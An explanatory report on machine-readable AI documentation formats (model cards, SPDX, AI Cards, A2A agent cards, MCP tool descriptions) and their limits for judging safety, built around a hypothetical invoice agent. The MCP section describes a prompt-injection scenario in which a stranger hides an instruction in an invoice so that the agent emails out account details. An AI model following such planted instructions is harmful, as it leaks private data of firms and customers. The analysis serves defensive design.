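# Machine-readable documentation of AI systems: what self-description can and cannot tell us about safety

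## What is machine-readable documentation of an AI system?

Machine-readable documentation describes an AI system in a fixed structure of named fields, so that software can use the description without a person interpreting it. A licence field holds a licence identifier and a date field holds a date, so a program that knows the format can search or compare thousands of descriptions. A schema defines which fields a document has and what kind of value each may hold. Developers attach these descriptions to trained models, datasets and test results, and increasingly to tools and to agents, which are programs in which a language model acts on someone's behalf. Almost all of them are self-descriptions, meaning they come from the system's maker, its operator or the system itself rather than from an outside examiner.

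In a hypothetical example, a small software vendor sells other firms an invoice agent. The agent reads a firm's invoices, works out which customers are late in paying, and emails them reminders. To build it, the vendor downloaded a language model that a laboratory had released, trained it further on a collection of invoices (fine-tuning), and connected it to the buyer's accounts and mailbox.

Before a firm's finance manager buys an AI agent that processes invoices, she wants to know how often it misreads a due date, what it does with an invoice that the customer disputes, and whether a stranger could persuade it to send him account details. A regulator wants to know who is responsible for the product, whose personal data it handles, what the vendor did about the risks it found, and whether the documentation still matches the version on sale. The firm's purchasing software, or another agent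 with a late invoice to submit, needs an address, an input format, a version number and a licence identifier, which agent cards and tool descriptions exist to provide. Such software can do little with a sentence like "performs well on most standard invoices", whereas the finance manager can at least ask what "most" means.

### From datasheets to system cards

The main document types are older than most of the machine-readable formats and were designed for human readers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed what people who assemble a training set should record about where the data came from and how they gathered it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a preprint the same year and published the paper in 2019. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model card as a structured summary of a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings and results,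 and limitations. IBM's FactSheets covered AI services and followed the form of the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue for other goods.

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of six documentation schemes with the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. FactSheets had the widest coverage, followed by model cards and a classification framework from the OECD. Most of the schemes covered data well, especially datasheets, but they lacked technical facts about the AI system. A follow-up comparison of 36 schemes found a gap in coverage of the AI system as a whole and the setting in which people use it.

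System cards address that gap. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, not from the model alone. This is true of the invoice agent, because even a perfect account of its language model would leave out the mailbox. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, covering safety tests and known weaknesses. Meta has 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

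Prose suits these documents because a person who reads "less accurate on handwritten invoices" can judge whether that matters for the invoices the buyer has. But nobody can compare fifty system cards without reading all fifty. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat complain that structure and format vary between companies and that all of the companies rely on manually written text. They propose a system card that gives each known safety flaw its own identifier, much like the CVE numbers security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. A program could then look up whether the vendor has fixed a given flaw.

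### A model card header, field by field

Hugging Face, the company whose Hub is a large public site for sharing models and datasets, already splits the model card in two. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a single file with prose for people under a header of metadata. The header is in YAML, a plain-text notation of names and values. For the model inside the invoice agent it might look like this:

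```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: openlab/base-8b
datasets:
  - invoicevendor/invoices-2025
language:
  - en
pipeline_tag: text-generation
---
```

The licence is recorded as a short identifier. The Hub displays it and lets visitors filter models by it, and a purchasing program can check it against a list of licences that the firm accepts. A vendor with its own terms enters `other`, with a name and a link to the text, which a person then has to read.

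`base_model` holds the identifier of the model the vendor started from. The Hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a compressed copy, an add-on or a merger of several models, though the uploader can set the relationship by hand. Visitors can then search for models that descend from a given model. If the laboratory discovers that its base model repeats private data from its training set, a search on this field will find only the descendants whose makers declared the base model.

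The `datasets` entry lists training data by Hub identifier, and the Hub turns each identifier into a link. The example doesn't show how much of each dataset the vendor used or what it filtered out. Data that was never on the Hub, such as the private mail of the vendor's earlier customers, has no obvious identifier to enter.

The header's `pipeline_tag` field gives the model's task. The Hub also uses this tag to choose the demonstration widget on the model's page and the programming interface behind it. For models built with the widely used transformers library, the Hub fills in the tag from a configuration file, but the uploader can override it.

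This header does not include intended use or limitations, which Hugging Face wants described in the card's prose below it. The header can carry one kind of warning, a `not-for-all-audiences` tag, which puts a click-through message in front of the page.

### What a test score has to carry with it

Hugging Face's older format for evaluation results keeps them in the header too, in a block named `model-index`. The example in the documentation is a score of 64.59 for the model Yi-34B on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prompt included 25 worked examples before each question, which can change the score, but the block records this only as "(25-Shot)" in the name of the metric.

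A newer format puts results in separate files. These files are used by Community Evals, a feature that collects scores from model pages into a leaderboard on the test dataset's page, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported. The format is still unsettled, and Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation is labelled "work in progress". Each result must include the dataset, the task within it and the value. The date, the source and a free-text note on the set-up are optional. If the invoice vendor had registered its own test, a file with the test's name, the task "due dates" and the value 0.97 would be valid.

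Three entries are not enough to compare two scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. A buyer who compared one of these scores with a rival model's score from the other harness could have mistaken a difference in software for a difference between the models.

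Every Eval Ever is a shared schema meant to prevent this, with a public store that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record includes who produced the result and whether they also developed the model. It identifies the model and the service or program used to run it, because the same model can behave differently on different services. It also includes generation settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Unknown settings are left blank rather than filled in with default values. The record gives the score's range and whether higher or lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure where lower is better but poor on many coding tests. An optional companion file can hold every question with the model's answer.

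Batzner and colleagues made few of these fields compulsory because a stricter schema would have excluded results that people had already published. That choice is sensible, but it allows incomplete records. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reading layer on top of this store and found at least one basic setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric in their collection. They also link each headline result to its evidence. For example, a reader can trace "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an accuracy score that the firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced section of a test named MATH-500. After interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which fields each kind of reader needs, they show the same record in a research view and a policy view.

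### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists all the components of a system. For the invoice agent, these are the language model, the libraries the vendor shipped for sending mail and reading PDF files, and everything those libraries depend on. A buyer's security team needs the whole list so that when someone finds a vulnerability in the mail library, the team can tell in minutes whether the firm runs it.

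The System Package Data Exchange, or SPDX, is an open standard for machine-readable records of a system's components. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software, including each part's supplier, origin, integrity, licence and known vulnerabilities. Compared with a Hugging Face header, it mainly adds links, so one record can connect the product to the model inside it, the model to its dataset, and each of them to a supplier.

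SPDX has nine profiles, of which only Core is mandatory, so a bill of materials can be valid without any AI section. The AI profile requires every AI package to link to exactly one "concluded" licence, meaning the one the record's author settled on after investigating. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide that compares the profile with Hugging Face's model cards, lists supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time as compulsory. "Purpose" here takes a value from a fixed list, such as "application" or "model", and has little to do with intended use. The safety risk assessment, degree of autonomy and performance metrics are optional.

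A reader may learn little from a metric even when it is filled in. A sample record from SPDX lists an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.4669192. The entry contains only that name and number, so the reader has to look elsewhere to find out which test produced the score.

The current stable version of SPDX is 3.0.1. SPDX published a first release candidate of version 3.1 for review in January 2026, warning that some features may change or disappear before the stable release. Its news list had no final 3.1 by early September. The candidate adds a profile for safety, along with others for services, hardware, supply chains and operations. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, also counts 76 types of relationship between parts, up from 59. The SPDX 3 text is also a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 5962. CycloneDX, the other widely used format for bills of materials, similarly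 has a component type for machine-learning models and room for a model card inside the component's entry.

### AI Cards: one intended use, described twice

The formats described so far give at most a line or two to what the product is for and whom it might hurt, which is what the finance manager and the regulator care about. AI Cards, a proposal by Golpayegani and colleagues, starts with those two subjects. Each card describes one intended use of one system, both as a visual summary for people and as a graph of linked statements for software.

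The card breaks intended use into five parts. For the invoice agent, the domain would be a firm's accounts, the purpose would be getting late bills paid, and the AI capability would be reading and writing text. The deployer would be the firm that bought the agent, and the AI subject, the person affected by the output, would be the customer who receives the reminder. Because that customer never chose the product, the card has entries for whether such a person knows that an AI system is at work and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its decisions. Further sections cover the system's components, its use of personal data, the likelihood and severity of its risks, planned changes, and the rules and standards it meets.

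The paper's worked example is Proctify, a fictional tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Its provider has found that it may be less accurate for students with darker skin and raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The machine-readable version can include these details, which the visual card only summarises. A program could then query the graph to check, for instance, whether the provider has recorded any measure against discrimination.

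Golpayegani and colleagues go further and suggest that grounding in formal logic helps make the information complete, correct and verifiable. This seems partly right for completeness but doubtful for correctness. A rule checker can find empty fields and contradictory entries. But if the provider recorded "diverse training data" as its measure against discrimination and the data are not diverse, the checker won't detect the error.

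There is little evidence so far that the cards are useful. In the first phase of validation, 23 master's students in data protection and AI law filled in a questionnaire after a presentation of the scheme. They gave it an average usability score of 66.3 out of 100 and broadly agreed that the machine-readable half would help automated tools, but four saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. This phase did not involve buying or inspecting a real system. The paper also follows the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, not the final text, and its authors expect to revise the underlying vocabulary as official standards appear.

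### Five tests of a description

A description can fail in several ways, and a check that catches one fault may be blind to the next. It helps to keep five tests apart:

- Validity: does the document fit its schema?
- Authenticity: does it come, unaltered, from its stated author?
- Accuracy: is it true?
- Completeness: does it leave out nothing material?
- Sufficiency: does it settle the safety question that the reader asked?

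Suppose that in June the vendor moved the invoice agent to a cheaper base model, and nobody edited the header above. The header is still valid, because `openlab/base-8b` is a well-formed identifier of a model on the Hub. It is also authentic, because the vendor uploaded it and nobody has changed it since. But it is now false, so if the maker of the cheaper model announces a flaw, a search for that model's descendants will miss the invoice agent.

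Automatic checks on these formats mostly test only whether a record is valid. When a contributor sends a record to Every Eval Ever, the software checks that the required fields are there, that each value has the right type and comes from the permitted list, and that the parts are consistent. A made-up score would pass these checks. Both scores for LLaMA 65B pass, and Batzner and colleagues keep both on purpose, with the difference in set-up visible.

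The word "verified" can confuse authenticity with accuracy. EvalEval, the coalition behind Every Eval Ever, puts a verified checkmark on results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. The checkmark shows who submitted the result. Hugging Face has its own "verified" badge for results with a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service using the evaluation program Inspect AI. That badge is evidence of how the result was produced, which bears much more directly on whether it is accurate. Digital signatures, like EvalEval's checkmark, are evidence of authenticity.

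Accuracy and completeness can conflict. Zhang and colleagues had language models write model and data cards from research papers, and compared the results with reference cards drawn from 2,541 matching sets of paper, code and Hub page. They measured completeness as the share of the reference card's fields that the generated card also filled. A card could therefore score 100% with every entry wrong, so quality needs a separate rating. They report a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Human authors presumably face it too, since anyone who has to fill every field will guess at some. The reference cards also could not contain a material fact that the developers had left out of all three sources.

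Even if the vendor corrected the base model named in the header and listed every dataset, the header would not answer the finance manager's question about the stranger and the account details. The header describes only the model, but the answer depends on the configuration, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and users. For example, it depends on whether the agent may write to addresses outside the customer list and whether a person approves each message.

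### What software can settle and what needs judgement

The clearest example is a file hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. Any change to the file produces a different code. If the bill of materials gives a hash for the model file, the buyer's software can compute the hash again and compare the two. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret or trust the vendor's wording. A match shows that the file is the one described, but not whether it is any good.

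Most other entries have a part that software can settle and a part that it cannot.

| Entry | Software can settle | Left over for people |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Whether the file is the one described | Whether the file is fit for the job |
| Licence | Whether the identifier exists and the firm accepts it | Whether the vendor had the right to grant it |
| Test score | Whether a second run with the same settings gives a similar number | Whether the test resembles the firm's own invoices |
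| Intended use | Whether the field has a value, and a permitted one | Whether a particular use falls inside it |

Intended use is harder to interpret. Suppose the vendor enters "sending payment reminders". One buyer sets the agent to threaten late payers with court, and another has it write every day to a customer who disputes the bill. Reasonable people could disagree about whether these messages are payment reminders, and they would have to consider the purpose of the restriction, local law and what customers tolerate. The five-part structure of AI Cards narrows the disagreement because it requires the vendor to name the person on the receiving end. A program can check whether the text of that entry matches the text of another card's entry.

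Agreement between programs cannot replace judgement either. Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft each card independently and measured how similar the drafts were. "Ethical considerations" was among the fields where the drafts agreed most closely, mainly because the source documents had so little on the subject.

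## How do agents and tools describe themselves to other software?

The two main formats that agents and tools use to describe themselves are the agent card, from the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and the tool description, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Software reads these descriptions when it is about to use an agent or tool, sometimes seconds before handing over a task. A model card header is read much earlier, when someone is deciding whether to adopt a model, often months before anyone relies on it. Both protocols are open standards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. A product can need both. For example, the invoice agent could receive a job from another agent through A2A, then call a mail tool through MCP to carry it out.

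Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. It renamed and restructured enough fields that most guides from 2025 are now wrong in the details. In August 2026 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the finance manager asks a general-purpose assistant to chase every customer whose payment is more than 30 days late. The assistant can't do this itself, so it acts as an orchestrator, an agent that reads other agents' descriptions and decides which of them gets a task. The firm has given it the web domains of three outside agents.

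For each domain, the assistant requests the file at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Because the path never varies, a client that knows a vendor's domain can find the card, but it must first learn the domain. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also allows clients to get cards from a catalogue or a manually entered setting, but the project's *Agent Discovery* page notes that catalogues have no standard programming interface. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft, separates lookups made before a task begins from those made during one, when an agent finds that it needs help. The assistant looks up its three domains before the task begins, so someone at the firm has at least seen the list.

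The card is normally public, even though the agent's working address requires a login. Ghumare warns developers not to put both behind the same login, because new clients could then never discover the agent. An agent may also offer a longer card, with extra skills, to clients that have already logged in, so an assistant that has not logged in may be choosing from an incomplete list.

The assistant's software now parses the three cards. Ordinary code handles the addresses and login requirements. The names and descriptions go into a language model's context (the text it works from), alongside the manager's request. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes this sequence and stresses that it runs without human review. Text written by an outside company ends up next to the manager's instructions, so a dishonest company has a reason to write it to influence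 the model.

A2A has no rule for the next step, choosing an agent. Each card lists skills, but vendors word them as they like, and the protocol gives a program no way to tell that one vendor's "payment reminders" and another's "dunning" are the same service. Ghumare points out that matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a call to a language model or a routing table written by the client's developers. Here the model picks the invoice agent, perhaps because an example request on its card is almost identical to what the manager typed. Ghumare compares such example requests to product copy.

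Once the model has chosen an agent, ordinary code takes over again. The card lists the agent's network interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The client gets a key or token through some other channel, because the card explains how to log in but doesn't contain credentials. It then sends a message containing the task, with a header that gives the protocol version. If the header is missing, the agent must assume the older version 0.3.

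The invoice agent can reply with a single message or open a task, which has an identifier and moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". By default, the client's call stays open until the task finishes or the agent needs something from the client. For a long job, the client can ask for an immediate reply and check back later, or give the agent an address for notifications. The agent returns the finished product, perhaps a list of the reminders sent, as an "artifact" in A2A's terminology.

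The "authorisation required" task state matters for safety. An agent can move a task to this state when it needs a credential or a person's approval, and explain the request. The A2A Protocol specification gives the example of approval before a destructive action. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The invoice agent could use this state to show the finance manager every email before it goes out. It could also send 200 emails without pausing, and no field on its card shows which design it uses.

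A2A treats each agent as opaque to the others, so agents can cooperate without access to each other's memory, tools or internal state. Vendors can keep their methods private, and agents built on different technology can work together. But an orchestrator connecting to a new agent has little besides that agent's card to use in deciding whether to share data such as a firm's list of debtors.

### The invoice agent's card

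A version 1.0 card for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Reminder Agent",
  "description": "Finds overdue invoices and emails reminders to customers.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Invoice Vendor Ltd",
    "url": "https://invoicevendor.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agent.invoicevendor.example/a2a",
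      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "buyerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{ "schemes": { "buyerKey": {} } }],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
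  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "send-reminders",
      "name": "Send payment reminders",
      "description": "Works out who is late and emails a polite reminder.",
      "tags": ["invoices", "reminders"],
      "examples": ["Remind every customer more than 30 days late."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The example uses 11 of the format's 14 top-level fields. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data objects, lists the same 14 fields as the specification and marks the same 8 as required.

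| Field | Required? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | Free text on what the agent is for |
| `skills` | Yes | Mostly free text: a name, description, tags and examples for each skill |
| `provider` | No | The organisation's name and web address |
| `version` | Yes | The vendor's version number for the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Where to connect, and with which protocol |
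| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features that the agent supports |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | File and data types that the agent accepts and returns |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | How a caller logs in |
| `signatures` | No | Evidence of who issued the card and that nobody has altered it |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | No | Links to documentation and an icon |

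Guirao Aguilera and colleagues class `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider` as the free-text fields. That is right for the top level, but login schemes and extensions listed under `capabilities` can also have descriptions. A client that pastes the whole card into its model's context includes those descriptions too.

The name of the `capabilities` field is misleading, because the field covers only technical features, such as streaming updates while a task runs, and not what the agent can do for a customer. An agent that doesn't declare push notifications there must answer a request for them with a specific error. The entries under `skills` impose no such requirement. The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. If the invoice agent advertises polite reminders and sends rude ones, it hasn't committed any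 breach of the protocol that a client's software could detect.

A required field must be present, but it can be empty. In the specification's example of how to prepare a card for signing, an empty description and an empty list of skills both stay in because those fields are required. Even the specification's full sample card puts the login requirement under `security` instead of `securityRequirements`, the name in the field table. A client that ignores unrecognised field names would miss the requirement until the agent refused its request.

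Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is a shortened version of the full format, with five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. These are roughly the minimum a client needs to choose an agent and reach it. There is no field for the organisation behind the agent, and in the full format that field is optional.

### No field for safety

None of the 14 fields states a safety property. The two security fields sound closest, but they describe how a caller proves its identity to the agent. They help protect the invoice agent from unauthorized callers, but they don't protect the firm from harm the agent might cause. The card has no field for test results, how long the vendor keeps the invoices, or which requests the agent refuses.

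A vendor could write "never discloses account details" in the description. The orchestrator's model would read the sentence and might prefer the agent because of it, but nothing in the card would distinguish the claim from one like "fast and friendly". The vendor could instead define an extension for safety information, since the card can list extensions, each with its own identifier and parameters. Clients written for that extension could then compare agents on it. Other clients could not interpret it, so an extension helps only if many vendors and clients adopt the same one.

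The card doesn't name the language model inside the agent either, so it would have stayed true when the vendor moved to a cheaper base model in June. That change made the Hugging Face header false. The vendor might have raised the card's `version` number, but the specification doesn't define which changes call for a new one. Clients may store a copy of a card and check the server from time to time for changes. After June they could well have found none, although the agent might now misread more due dates.

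### What an MCP tool description contains

MCP descriptions cover smaller units. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of the accounts or a way to send mail, and the client is the part of an AI application that connects to it. After connecting, the client asks for a list of tools and receives an entry for each. The invoice agent's mail tool might have this one:

```json
{
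  "name": "send_reminder",
  "description": "Email a payment reminder to the customer on an invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "message": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "message"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
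    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` describes the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying how data must be structured. Software can use it to reject a call that lacks an invoice number before any email is sent. The schema requires `message` to be text but doesn't restrict what the text contains, so both a polite reminder and a threat of court action are valid.

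The `description` is free text, and the language model uses it to decide when the tool is useful. Model Context Protocol (2025) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the conversation and the user's request. The document recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of that check to whoever builds the application.

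The `annotations` block is optional. It holds four yes-or-no values, each with a default that applies if the server's author leaves it out.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
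| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data and reach the outside world.

The mail tool isn't read-only, a second call would send a second email, and the message goes to someone outside the firm. But its `destructiveHint` is false, because sending an email doesn't delete or overwrite anything. A reminder sent to the wrong customer could still reveal somebody else's debt, and it can't be unsent. MCP's annotations describe a tool's effect on data and systems, which overlaps only partly with the harm it can do to people.

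### Why the annotations are only hints

An annotation is a claim by the server's author and does not restrict what the code does. A tool marked as read-only could still delete an invoice archive. The client would receive a valid description, and no step in the protocol checks that description against the program's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) therefore instructs clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, including annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

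Annotations can still save effort with a server the client already trusts, such as one the firm's own staff wrote. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a client that approves read-only tools automatically and asks for confirmation before it runs a destructive one. With such a client, the finance manager would see fewer prompts and might read the remaining ones more carefully.

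If an unfamiliar server marks a tool as destructive, the client loses little by believing it and asking the user before running the tool. The client needs some reason to trust the server before believing that a tool is harmless, because acting on that claim means skipping a check, even though it would be the most useful claim to have about an unfamiliar server.

Even if every author were honest, annotations would have a second weakness. They describe one tool at a time, but some of the worst risks come from combinations of tools. The software developer Simon Willison has warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The invoice agent combines all three in its normal work, because it reads the firm's accounts, opens invoices that anyone may have written, and sends email. A stranger could hide an instruction in an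 invoice to email out a customer's account details, and the agent might follow it.

The server's author can truthfully mark the tool that opens invoices as read-only, so a client may approve it without asking, even though the tool lets in the stranger's text. The Model Context Protocol post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested separate labels for tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out. Software that runs the agent could then refuse to combine all three in one chain of actions, or stop and ask a person. Unlike the four current annotations, these labels would bear directly on the finance manager's question about the stranger and the account details, but they would still be claims by the server's author.

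The project is considering several proposals to define such labels. Model Context Protocol has also set up an interest group to look at annotations as a whole, after receiving six proposals to change them. The group's remit includes labels on a tool's responses as well as on the tool itself. Labels on responses could help with the invoice agent, because the tool that opens invoices handles both the firm's own documents and files from strangers, and a fixed label on the tool can't distinguish between them.

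MCP's November 2025 specification has no server-wide equivalent of the agent card. When a client connects, the server gives its name, version and supported features, and the client then asks for the list of tools. Contributors have proposed a server card at a well-known web address, which would let a client read about a server before connecting. Such a card would make servers easier to find and compare, but it wouldn't make their authors' claims more trustworthy.

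### Agent skills and OASF

An agent skill, despite the name, is not one of the skills listed on an agent card. It is a folder of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them, in a format that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and later published as an open standard. The main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a short header:

```yaml
---
name: payment-reminders
description: Write and send reminders for overdue invoices. Use when a customer has missed a due date.
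---
```

Only these two entries are required. The agent first reads just the headers of its installed skills, so a large collection takes up little of its context. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the instructions below the header and may run scripts from the same folder. The header can also include a licence and, as an experimental feature, a list of tools that the skill may use without asking each time. This list grants permissions but doesn't commit the skill to using only those tools.

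A skill differs from the other formats because most of the file is instructions that the agent acts on, rather than a description of a program. A buyer can read the whole skill and look for dangerous steps, which is impossible with an opaque A2A agent. Any scripts still need an ordinary code review, and the agent may not follow the instructions exactly.

The instructions can also be incomplete. *Implement A2A Agent Card*, a file of this kind from Is It Agent Ready, gives a coding agent instructions for publishing an agent card. Its list of requirements omits two of the eight required fields (the default input and output types) and the tags that every skill on a card must have. The file links to a fuller description of the schema, but an agent that worked from the list alone would publish an invalid card.

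The Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) gives vendors shared categories for skills they would otherwise describe in different words. It comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started and that now belongs to the Linux Foundation. An OASF record lists an agent's name, version, authors and location, and classifies its skills and areas of work using the shared categories. A program can then find all the agents in a category without using a language model to interpret each vendor's prose. Optional modules hold other material, including A2A and MCP details, so a record can include those formats instead of replacing them.

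A shared list of categories leaves out detail. It may separate an invoice agent from a travel agent, but it could easily put a service that sends polite reminders in the same category as one that harasses debtors. The vendor also chooses the categories for its own agent, so the shared list makes its claims easier to compare but no more accurate.

### What each format covers

The table below compares these formats with the Hugging Face header and the SPDX AI profile. "Permissions" here means what the agent, tool or model may do with a buyer's data and accounts, and excludes licence terms and login requirements for callers.

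| Format | Identity | Capability | Permissions | Evaluation results | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Name and version; provider and signatures optional | Skills in free text; input and output types | No field | No field | No field |
| MCP tool description | Tool name; the server gives its own name and version on connection | Free text and an input schema | No limits, only optional hints about the tool's effects | No field | No field |
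| Agent skill | Skill name; author only as optional metadata | Free text, then the full instructions | Optional list of pre-approved tools | No field | Only what the author writes into the instructions |
| OASF record | Name, version and authors | Shared categories and free text | No core field | No core field; modules can add them | No core field; modules can add them |
| Hugging Face header | Base model and training datasets; the uploader's account appears on the page | Task tag and languages | No field | Optional scores, in the header or in separate files | No field |
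| SPDX AI profile | Supplier, version and download location | A "purpose" from a fixed list | No field, though degree of autonomy is optional | Optional metrics | Optional safety risk assessment |

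## Do common formats help systems work together?

Common formats have made it much easier for AI systems to exchange messages, but there is far less evidence that they help systems interpret those messages the same way. Software engineers call the first syntactic interoperability and the second semantic interoperability, and two programs can easily have only the first.

Suppose the finance manager's assistant sends the invoice agent a list of unpaid invoices, each with a field named `days_outstanding`. The firm's accounts system counts from the invoice date, but the agent's vendor assumed it counts from the due date. The firm gives customers 30 days to pay, so an invoice issued 35 days ago is only 5 days late. The agent reads 35, concludes that the customer is more than 30 days late, and sends a reminder.

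Both programs have followed A2A correctly. The field holds a number, as expected, and the task ends in the state "completed". Nothing triggers an error, so the mistake will probably go unnoticed until a customer complains. A precise definition of the field would have prevented it, but A2A and MCP are general-purpose protocols and leave such definitions to whoever builds each agent or tool.

### How widely developers use MCP and A2A

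A common protocol saves work because developers don't need a separate connector for every pair of products. Connecting ten AI applications to ten services could take 100 connectors, but with a shared protocol, each of the 20 products needs to support only that protocol, and only once.

MCP is widely used. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites figures for the protocol's first year from Anthropic, which created it: more than 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits and 10,000 active servers. ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor supported it as clients. ChatGPT's support is perhaps the strongest evidence of adoption, because its maker competes directly with Anthropic. The download figure is weaker evidence, since automated build systems often download the same package many times.

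Chidambaram and colleagues also searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, in June 2026 and found 148,919 projects that matched MCP-related terms. They kept 33,319 after removing empty, inactive and very small ones. New projects peaked in April 2025 and again in March 2026, and the second wave accounts for about half of the total. About 94% of the projects use MCP to build something else, such as email access or trading tools, rather than to study or extend the protocol. These are counts of code, and a project on GitHub may have no users.

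Much of this code gives agents a new way to use existing services. Chidambaram and colleagues describe an earlier study of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on an existing web interface. Most of the servers' tools just passed requests to that interface, and the median server exposed only 19% of the available operations.

There is less evidence for A2A. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways for agents to find each other. It lists GitHub, Anthropic and Cloudflare as users of the MCP registry, but only Google's own tutorials for A2A agent cards. In 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found just 310 valid cards on 36.1 million domains. Companies can announce support for A2A without putting any agents on the public web.

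The crawl must have missed many agents. It requested cards from registered domains, so it would probably have missed one published only at a subdomain such as `agent.invoicevendor.example`. It also kept only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many cards written for earlier versions.

Agents inside companies are a larger gap, because they may sit on a private network and appear only in an internal registry or settings file that an outside crawler can't read. Guo and colleagues describe one such registry, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which automatically lists agents that staff build with Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry. The crawl is therefore good evidence that few organisations offered A2A agents to strangers in 2026, but poor evidence of how much companies use the protocol internally.

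Adoption figures also don't show that any two products work together. A conformance test gives more direct evidence, because it sends an implementation standard requests and checks the replies. The crawl's validity check was much weaker, since it confirmed only that the required fields were present.

Version changes can break connections. When A2A moved to version 1.0, the invoice vendor had to rewrite its card and update its server. Some customers still use clients built for version 0.3, so the vendor must either run both versions for a while or ask those customers to upgrade.

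### The defects in 10,831 MCP servers

Tool descriptions give better evidence on meaning, because a model choosing a tool usually can't see the code behind it. For *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sites in March 2025. They extracted the tools' descriptions from the source code and paired each with the code that implements the tool. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then listed the problems in each pair and grouped similar ones. Wang and colleagues sorted the resulting 18 kinds of defect into four categories.

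| Heading | Defects, with the number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449); unclear limits on what the tool does (1,137); undeclared behaviour (931); described behaviour that doesn't exist (572); wrong parameter type (203); inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894); confusing account of the function (3,572); nothing on when to use the tool (2,972); confusing account of when to use it (1,583) |
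| Completeness | Nothing on what the tool returns (3,093); parameter not described (1,285); side effects missing (773); parameter type missing (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); function described twice (154) |

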